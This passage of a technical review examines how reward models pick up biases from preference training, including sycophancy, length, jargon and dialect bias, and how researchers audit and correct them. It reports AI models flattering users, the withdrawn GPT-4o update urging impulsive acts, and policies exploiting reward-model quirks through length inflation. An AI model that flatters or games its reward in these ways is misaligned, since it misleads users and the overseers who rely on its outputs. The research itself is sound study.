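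The reward models scored correction higher on most prompts and agreement higher on roughly 30–40%, with similar rates across models. The instructions may have changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, so an agreeing response might have scored well because it sounded encouraging. The researchers didn't control for length or the strength of sentiment.

The next experiment tested whether the gaps predicted behaviour by applying best-of-N selection to ordinary responses from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with positive gaps and fell on prompts with negative gaps. Some relationship was to be expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. The experiment still shows that a gap measured on artificial responses carries over to ordinary ones from another model. A version of the language model trained with reinforcement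 learning was also more sycophantic than its starting version, but this single comparison doesn't show that the reward gap was the cause.

Earlier results are mixed. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this is because agreement is only one of the things the reward model scores highly. They also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding an explicit user request for truthful answers to the conversations it scored. Best-of-N selection with this version gave more truthful responses.

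Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward directly, but used automated judges instead of human annotators. They wrote pairs of grading instructions, one emphasising a value such as supportiveness and the other its opposite, and trained a small Llama model on the scores from each. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the paired models grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000, and it was in the expected direction for all 20 values. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

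The mechanism may explain only a small part of the sycophancy in finished models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers, usually comes before preference training. After this stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

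The covariance formula predicts some of this. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, one model already agreed 92% of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase. The formula could also account for the decreases, but only if training favoured correction on those prompts. But in all three families, the responses people or models chose scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

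Much of the fine-tuning data came from other language models that had already gone through preference training, so fine-tuning may have passed on an older bias. Human comparisons also can't be the only source of the problem, because the largest rise in one model family's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

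In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The company's fullest account of the episode is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later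 called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an inference. Its "early assessment" is that the changes together may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believes that they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It doesn't report training the model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed. OpenAI had been less cautious in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and presented the model's behaviour as the result.

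The explanation is plausible, because adding a reward signal can change the sign of the overall gap. Suppose the main signal has a gap of −0.5, favouring correction, and user ratings have a gap of +1. With weights of 90% and 10%, the combined gap is −0.35. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is +0.1, and training starts to increase agreement. These invented figures show how a useful signal could cause trouble once it has enough weight. If users tend to approve of agreement, a test that measures their approval has the same bias as the reward, which may be why the user test failed to catch the problem.

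### When people label their own prompts

Thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward model trained on these ratings is more sycophantic than one trained on other people's labels. Annotators might prefer agreement because it seems kind or supportive, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's false belief and choose the response that matches it. A user rating responses to her own prompt is much more likely to hold that belief than a stranger is.

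Suppose people who hold a false belief prefer the response that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers that response 30% of the time. If users who hold the belief label the responses to their own prompts, the log-odds of choosing agreement are 1.39. If independent annotators label them instead and a quarter hold the belief, they choose agreement 42.5% of the time, and the log-odds are −0.30. But if 60% of the annotators hold the belief, they choose agreement 60% of the time. Independent labelling would therefore help least with common misconceptions.

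The conjecture is still untested. It fits the strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses in their own conversations. But the overall preference for agreement was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF, and the datasets also differ in their instructions, annotators and the responses being compared. A direct test would show the same responses to the person who wrote each prompt and to strangers.

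### The smallest penalty that restores the starting rate

Developers who can't remove the bias from the comparisons can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of each response that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out how large it needs to be to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\kappa r}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over its corrections. With the penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

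$$e^{-\kappa\lambda}\,\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

The odds stay the same when this equals 1, so the penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the simple case, where all agreeing responses score 1 and all corrections score 0, the penalty λ is 1 at any κ and agreement stays at 20%. If rewards vary within each group, the penalty depends on κ. In the third row of the earlier table, it is 0.33 at κ = 1 and zero at κ = 2, where training already reduces agreement without a penalty. Subtracting the full reward gap of 0.85 would overcorrect at both values of κ.

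The paper proves that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, the model trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. The penalty lowers the probability of every agreeing response by the same factor, so the model's preferences among agreeing responses stay the same, as do its preferences among corrections.

The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that was already there, so if most of it arises in earlier stages, as Yang and colleagues found, most of it would remain. A separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not suit new prompts. The researchers therefore propose a single λ that keeps average agreement at its starting level, although sycophancy could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

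The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a way to tell when the user's belief is false so that it doesn't penalise the model for agreeing with people who are right. Agreement can be subtle, as when a response never endorses a claim but mentions only the evidence for it. If a detector misses a fifth of the agreeing responses in the simple case and the developer sets λ to 1, agreement rises from 20% to 25% at κ = 1, to 36% at κ = 2 and to 75% at κ = 4, because training increasingly favours the agreeing responses that the detector misses.

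Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic responses from a reward model's internal activations. They then scaled the probe's score so that it varied three-quarters as much as the reward across responses to the same prompt, and subtracted it from the reward.

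The model gave feedback on 300 poems after the user had said that they liked or disliked each one. A sycophantic model gives warmer feedback when the user likes the poem. As N increased towards 32, best-of-N selection widened this difference with the ordinary reward but narrowed it with the penalised reward.

The experiment shows that a detector can work well enough to reverse the effect of selection on one task. It did not use reinforcement learning, which can exploit a probe's mistakes much more than choosing among 32 responses can. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle. They also did not measure whether the penalty made the feedback less useful.

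## Auditing a reward model for inherited biases

Many users of a reward model didn't train it or collect its comparisons, but they can still audit it. The auditor chooses a feature that shouldn't matter much, such as length, makes pairs of responses that differ only in that feature, and scores both responses with the model. People judge the same pairs, and the auditor counts how often the model's preference differs from the majority's. If the training comparisons are public, the auditor can also check whether the feature was more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

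### Making the pairs

Comparing the average scores of long and short responses in an existing dataset is easier but can mislead, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. For example, if the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that only penalises typos will appear to penalise negativity.

Having a language model rewrite each response avoids this problem, but the rewriter also makes changes that nobody requested. In one of the paper's examples, a film review full of typos begins with a vowel and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant but also corrects the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

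RATE has the language model rewrite the review again, so that it begins with a vowel as before, and compares the two rewrites:

$$\text{effect} = r(\text{rewritten twice}) - r(\text{rewritten once})$$

Both rewrites have correct spelling and score −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. If the original response lacks the feature, the subtraction is reversed.

Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two conditions. The rewriter must make the same kinds of unrequested changes whether it adds or removes the feature, and those changes must affect the score equally in both cases. They tested the method by adding more and more typos to reviews that began with a vowel. The simpler methods' estimates showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. On leading reward models, RATE's estimate of the effect of length was much smaller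 than the estimate from comparing averages. They suggest that reported "length bias" may come mainly from poor measurement.

### Skew and miscalibration

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* summarises an audit with two numbers. Skew is how often the reward model gives the version with the feature a higher score. Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. For *N* pairs,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

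where $m_i$ is 1 if the reward model scores the version with the feature higher in pair *i*, and $h_i$ is 1 if most people prefer that version. Both are otherwise 0.

Suppose people prefer the longer response in 40 of 100 pairs, and the reward model does too. Both have a skew of 40%. Miscalibration is zero if these are the same 40 pairs, but 80% if they are 40 different pairs, because the model and people then disagree on 80 of the 100. A good reward model should therefore favor the longer response in the same pairs as people do, even if the resulting skew is far from 50%.

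Neither number measures the size of the score difference. If a reward model favours the longer response by 0.1 in 60 pairs and the shorter one by 1 in the other 40, its skew is 60%, but its average reward gap is −0.34, which favours the shorter response. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of these differences, so an auditor should also report the average gap.

### Five features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests length, list formatting, technical jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The questions for length, formatting and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The researchers generated the sycophancy questions because these had to express an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy. The vagueness questions were about language research, where a good answer has to be specific. GPT-4o wrote the responses and rewrote them twice using the RATE method, and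 three people judged each pair.

The audit covered four reward models built on Gemma and Llama, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. On average, they conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. They favoured the structured response in 89.5% of pairs and the verbose one in 60.1%.

The reward models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time, but people preferred them about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The reward models' preference for length was much milder but further from human judgement, since people chose the verbose response in just 33.7% of pairs. The reward models were almost neutral on jargon, choosing it 47.5% of the time, while people chose it only 20.9% of the time. If the two sets of choices on jargon had been unrelated, they would have conflicted in about 49% of pairs. They conflicted in more than 50%, so the reward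 models' scores were no guide to which uses of jargon people would accept.

Miscalibration also exceeded 50% for vagueness. It was 40.6% for sycophancy, although the reward models chose the agreeable response slightly less often than people did. Three commercial language models used as judges preferred the agreeable response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of the conflict probably comes from the human votes. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three annotators voting at random would score 75% on average. The actual annotators scored lower than that, with 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so a majority vote on a single pair is weak evidence of what people in general prefer. Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 85.7%, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the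 questions required expertise.

### Checking the training labels

The researchers next looked for the five features in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

The researchers correlated each feature with the choices people and reward models made in the rewritten pairs, to see how much the reward models relied on the features. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The paper concludes that reward models may magnify small imbalances in their training data.

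The preference for jargon may have another explanation. The reward models chose the response with more jargon slightly less often in the audit than annotators did in the training data, so they hadn't magnified the preference in the labels. The larger discrepancy is between the training labels and the judgments people made in the audit. In ordinary data, a response with more jargon may also be more accurate or complete, and annotators may choose it for those reasons. When two responses differ mainly in jargon, people may notice it more and dislike it. A reward model can therefore learn to reward jargon itself from choices that annotators made for good reasons.

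### Training on counterfactual examples

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tries to break these associations with counterfactual data augmentation. The researchers took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward model further to prefer the original chosen response. Each feature needed 500 to 1,000 new pairs.

This reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table shows the changes for each feature in percentage points.

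| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also reduced the skew, to 45.2% for length and to about 23% for jargon, which is close to people's 20.9%.

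The method teaches the reward model that a feature is bad by making the response with that feature the worse one in every new pair, without asking people whether they agree. This is reasonable for vagueness, but people like structured responses, so training against structure can move the reward model away from human judgement. GPT-4o also wrote both the test pairs and the new training pairs, following much the same instructions, so some of the improvement may come from the reward model learning to recognise GPT-4o's particular way of being vague or technical.

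A later audit suggests that overcorrection is already common. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, about 170 words, and then with a correct one that a language model had padded to about 480 words. An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded, apparently because it was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was padded.

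### What the base model contributes

A reward model can also have biases that its preference data didn't cause. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma and Llama differed in whether they scored "Love" or "Freedom" higher as the greatest thing ever, and investigated whether the difference came from the underlying language models.

The researchers first checked that the result wasn't a quirk of one question by asking 54 versions of it, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They ranked the scores that ten reward models gave to words from a psychological dictionary. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing,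 so the reward models weren't simply giving certain words high scores whatever the question.

The reward models differed in similar ways on a second dictionary, which covers moral values. When the prompt asked for the best thing, models built on Llama ranked words about authority and fairness higher than models built on Gemma did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference on care clearly reversed. The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so they are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

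The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. KL-regularised training multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward. Running this backwards, we can treat Llama as if someone had produced it by training Gemma, and ask what reward they would have used:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

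This formula gives extreme scores to words that neither model would use. If Llama gives a junk word a probability of one in a billion and Gemma gives it one in a trillion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. The researchers therefore multiply the logarithm by the word's average probability under the two models. The junk word's score drops almost to zero, while a word with a 50% probability under Llama and 10% under Gemma scores 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48.

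On this measure, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference between achievement and relationship words also appeared in the models before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. It must therefore have arisen in pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models to separate the base model's contribution from that of the preference data. They trained small Llama and Gemma models on the same comparisons with the same settings, so any remaining difference had to come from the base model. With about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. When they varied the data, using more of it helped narrow the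 gap, but its source made little difference.

Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap between reward models based on Llama and Gemma, but not the gap with Qwen. The researchers tested only small base models and one pair of value dimensions. Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly. The method used to train those models is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's values.

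A reward model can inherit a bias from its base model's pretraining as well as from the preference data, so a biased reward model is not proof of biased annotators. To find the source, a developer can train several base models on the same comparisons. If the bias differs between them, it comes at least partly from pretraining. The developer can also train one base model on several sets of comparisons, to see whether the bias changes with the preference data and so comes at least partly from it. If the bias appears in every model, its source remains unclear, because different base models learn from similar text and different annotators may share the same habits. The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* shared their preference data, so their average scores can't separate the two sources.

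### Dialect

Audits can also test whether a reward model treats dialects equally. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and compared the results with those for what the paper calls White Mainstream English, often known as standard American English.

The audit started with 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, excluding any that involved programming. Software then converted each prompt and its two responses into African American Language, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One reward model correctly scored a refusal above a response that supplied a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking after the conversion.

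All 17 reward models chose the better response less often after conversion to African American Language. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Every model also scored the mainstream English version of a response higher than the African American Language version, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Training a system on these scores would therefore push it to answer speakers of African American Language in mainstream English.

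However, the converted text may have scored badly because it was unnatural. In earlier tests of the spelling rules, African American Language speakers rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Nine reward models scored African American Language significantly higher on these pairs, six scored mainstream English higher, and two showed no significant difference.

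The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because they were mostly social media posts and the researchers had to score them without a prompt, which is not how people use reward models. The study shows that these reward models penalise the converted text, but not that they would penalise the way people actually write. A better test would use prompts and responses written by speakers of the dialect, as the researchers suggest. Scoring mainstream text with an equal number of arbitrary spelling changes would also show how much of the penalty comes from unfamiliar spelling.

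Even confirming a penalty would not identify its source. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in preference datasets and suggest that this partly explains the loss of accuracy, but the base models could have contributed too. The ideal score is also unclear. In one study they cite, speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot using the dialect as less trustworthy than one using standard English. A reward model might therefore reasonably favour replies in standard English for some users, but it should still score the better response higher in either dialect.

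### What an audit can miss

Audits of this kind test only features that somebody has thought of. Fein and colleagues found two that earlier audits had missed. Moving the correct answer within a list changed accuracy by 2% to 28%. Scores also rose or fell with how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models. This correlation was only about 0.1 on average but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

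Researchers have started to automate the search for biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and repeatedly refine them. They found that a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for the scores of 50 pairs and tested them on altered responses. The tests left six likely biases, including a preference for prestigious-sounding language. Training on examples based on these biases improved three reward models' results on two bias tests. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model to find its own failures, without a list of features.

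Automated methods can also search the training labels. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for features that predicted the chosen response in RewardBench 2. It found length, formatting and, for mathematics questions, an opening sentence that sounds like a teacher's. On safety questions, responses with an apologetic refusal had 161 times the odds of being chosen. That preference may be correct, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so people still have to decide whether a pattern found by the search is a bias.

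The other weakness is that the pairs may differ in ways the auditor didn't intend. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the short response mentions that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions lower levels of the hormone cortisol. A reward model that scores it higher may be rewarding the extra information rather than the length. Rewriting twice doesn't solve this. The rewriter adds facts when it lengthens a response and removes them when it shortens one, so the errors don't cancel. Auditors therefore have to read a sample of the pairs themselves, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a rewrite is good enough is subjective.

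## Correcting bias while the reward model is trained

An audit can show that a reward model favours long answers, but retraining it on the same comparisons would produce the same preference. To prevent this, a developer has to add information that the comparisons don't contain. The methods differ mainly in what information they add.

| Approach | What the developer must know in advance | Main weakness |
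|---|---|---|
| Give suspect labels less weight | How to recognise a biased choice | Misses any bias the detector can't recognise |
| Separate a surface feature from quality | Which feature, and how to measure it | Leaves other features alone and can remove real quality |
| Train on altered answers | Which changes should affect the reward | Depends on how clean the alterations are |

### Why losses built for noise don't remove bias

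Many published losses tolerate wrong labels, but they usually assume that the errors are random. One example is the first section's correction for a known flip rate ε, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

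If raters choose answer A with frequency *p*, this loss fits the reward to a corrected frequency of (*p* − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

The biased raters in the first section chose the better answer, A, only 37.8% of the time, which gave a reward difference of −0.50 instead of 1. A developer who mistakes the bias for a 20% flip rate gets a corrected frequency of 29.6% and a difference of −0.87, which is further from the truth. For any assumed flip rate ε below 50%, the correction moves frequencies away from 50%, so it cannot reverse a preference that the bias has turned the wrong way.

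Extra data helps only against random errors, not systematic bias. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random errors affected 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and training still followed the same trend as with clean labels, though the theory predicts this only with more comparisons. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) randomly swaps the two responses to make the label flip rate the same for both positions, but this doesn't remove a preference for long responses, because swapping doesn't change their length. Combining several reward models has a similar limit, because models trained on the same labels often share systematic errors, as *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

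Even noise that researchers call systematic may not be biased in this sense. *PORT* (2026) simulates "systematic annotation errors" by making the chance of a label flip depend on the difference in reward. These errors are concentrated in close comparisons, but they don't favour any particular kind of answer.

A more flexible approach estimates the reliability of each label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, do this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They give each comparison a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and model the probability of its label as

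$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

where *p* is the probability that the true preference agrees with the label. A weight of 1 trusts the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. Training starts from an ordinary fit and then lowers the weights of labels that the fitted model strongly contradicts. When the researchers flipped 10–30% of the labels, the trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels grew.

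The method's guarantee holds only if the first fit points in the right direction. This condition may still hold when a bias affects a minority of comparisons. But if most labels on some type of comparison are biased, the first fit learns the bias, and the method then treats the unbiased labels as unreliable. A single label also contains little evidence about its own reliability. If two responses differ in reward by 1 and a label has a 50% chance of having been flipped, the best possible test for whether it was flipped is wrong 27% of the time, even when the true rewards are known.

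### Giving suspect labels less weight

The missing information can come from a judge, a language model that reads each comparison and estimates the probability *D* that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Horter and colleagues use this estimate to set β separately for each comparison:

$$\beta = \text{logistic}\bigl(k(\theta - D)\bigr) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

θ is a threshold, and *k* sets how sharply β falls once *D* passes it. In the larger test, *k* was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a choice with *D* = 0.2 gets a β of logistic(6), or 0.998, while a choice with *D* = 0.8 gets logistic(−12), or 0.000006. The reward model is trained to minimise $-\log \sigma(\beta(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}))$, so the second choice has almost no effect on training.

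Giving each label its own β can reverse a biased preference, which the single β per feedback type that Ghosal and colleagues fitted cannot do. Suppose three labels favour a biased answer for every one that favours the sound answer. The fitted reward then favours the sound answer if the β of the sound label is more than three times that of each biased label. Estimates of 0.35 for the sound choice and 0.45 for the biased one meet this condition, giving β values of 0.82 and 0.18, but estimates of 0.38 and 0.42 give only 0.65 and 0.35.

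The judge has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question, because someone with statistical training may answer the Linda problem correctly, and her label is especially useful. When Horter and colleagues based β only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, the trained model did no better than with a fixed β.

They tested the method on CogBias, a dataset of about 29,000 multiple-choice test cases covering 29 biases. They reduced each case to its least biased (sound) and most biased options, and simulated annotators who chose the biased option three times as often as the sound one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a small language model, Mistral 7B. Before this training, the language model chose the sound option 42.4% of the time. Afterward, it did so 67.6% of the time with the method and about 1.7% of the time when β was fixed. The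 method reached 82.7% with equal numbers of sound and biased labels, and 53.5% with five biased labels for each sound one.

A second dataset, BRU, has only 205 questions, 21 of them for testing. The method reached 49.2% on BRU, compared with 9–10% with a fixed β. Its score was 8.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, but with so few test questions the improvement could be due to chance.

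These are large effects, but the test favoured the method. The biased labels were simulated, and each question had one answer that the researchers could treat as sound. They also used known answers to choose *k* and θ and to calibrate the judge on CogBias. For this calibration, they used 20 examples of each bias and reversed the judge's scores for biases where it tended to pick the wrong answer. The paper's claim that the system learned without "privileged information about the bias" is therefore too strong. Calibrating on so few examples can also make the judge worse. A judge that is right 60% of the time has about a one in eight chance of getting fewer than half of the 20 examples right, which would lead the researchers to reverse scores that were usually correct.

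The gains depended heavily on how accurately the judge detected each bias. Compared with a fixed β, the trained model improved by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy.

### Separating length from quality

A developer who knows which surface feature causes the bias does not need to judge every label. Length is the usual test case because it is easy to measure. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained language models on three sets of comparisons and found that responses became longer each time. On WebGPT, a set of human choices between answers to questions, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When they compared only responses of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. On the other two datasets,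 27% and 53% remained.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. The simulated annotators may also have favored longer responses, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model produced even longer answers, which won only 48% of the time.

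Annotators chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues tried removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. Balancing the data this way barely changed the correlation on a dataset of conversations. It worked better for technical questions. The model trained after balancing wrote shorter answers, and simulated annotators preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time.

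*ODIN* (2024) keeps all the comparisons and gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. In simplified form, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\Delta r^Q + \Delta r^L\bigr) + \bigl|\rho(r^Q, \text{length})\bigr| - \rho(r^L, \text{length}) + \bigl|W_Q W_L^\top\bigr|$$

where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, ρ is the correlation within a batch, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights that produce the two scores. The first term makes the sum of the scores predict people's choices. The two correlation terms move the influence of length out of the quality score and into the length score, and the last term discourages the scores from relying on the same internal features. After training, the developer discards the length score and uses only the quality score for reinforcement learning.

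This reduced the correlation between reward and length to −0.03, with accuracy only slightly below that of an ordinary reward model (69.2% compared with 70.1%). But when people had preferred the shorter answer, the quality score ranked it higher only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3%. A correlation of zero over all responses doesn't rule out a preference for the longer answer to a particular prompt, because prompts differ in how long and how highly scored their answers tend to be. Eight students who compared responses of similar length from models trained with each reward preferred *ODIN*'s.

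Discarding the length score is essential. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) instead gave reward models the length of each response as an extra input, along with measures of refusal, toxicity and relevance. The best ROC-AUC, which measures how well scores separate chosen from rejected responses, rose from below 0.74 to 0.84. The features therefore help predict people's choices, but when those choices are biased, a model that predicts them more accurately also reproduces more of the bias.

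Developers can also correct the scores of a finished reward model. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each character or token. A more flexible method uses locally weighted regression to estimate how reward varies with length, then subtracts that estimate. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses both as baselines for a method that adjusts selected neurons to reduce five biases at once.

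Recent results suggest that models can improve without writing more. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports the lowest correlation with length of the methods it compares, and the highest average benchmark score after reinforcement learning, 66.20. The correlation was still 0.468, which can't be compared with *ODIN*'s because the two were measured on different test data. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales rewards during reinforcement learning without changing the reward model. With this method, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved from 77.2 to 92.8 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, while its average response grew only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens, compared with 2,343 after standard training.

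### When the correction creates another bias

Shorter answers don't prove that a correction has worked. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty of 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. Its responses became shorter but also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

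When two features are correlated, correcting the reward for one can also change how often the other appears. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, 80% of the long ones are cautious because caveats take up space, and 80% of the short ones are confident. If the corrected reward is 1 lower for long answers than for short ones and κ = 1, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 64%, although the reward doesn't depend on confidence.

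Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection or a new bias. Two rewards can be identical on every response in the test set and still differ on the responses a model writes after training. Adding more test responses of the same kind, or even their true rewards, doesn't solve this. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success. They also retested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models and found failures that the usual evaluation had hidden.

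One proposed test of a corrected reward model is to optimise against it, by best-of-N selection or further training, starting from at least two different language models. The developer then measures whether the new responses are correct and how their length, confidence and sycophancy have changed. This test can miss changes in features the developer doesn't measure.

### Training on altered answers

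A developer may know what makes an answer good without knowing which surface features the reward model will exploit. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, designed a method called Crome for this situation. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, list the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, and used it to create two kinds of training pair:

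- **Causal pairs.** The language model rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- **Neutral pairs.** Two answers appear under an unrelated question. Neither is any use there, so the reward model learns to score them equally.

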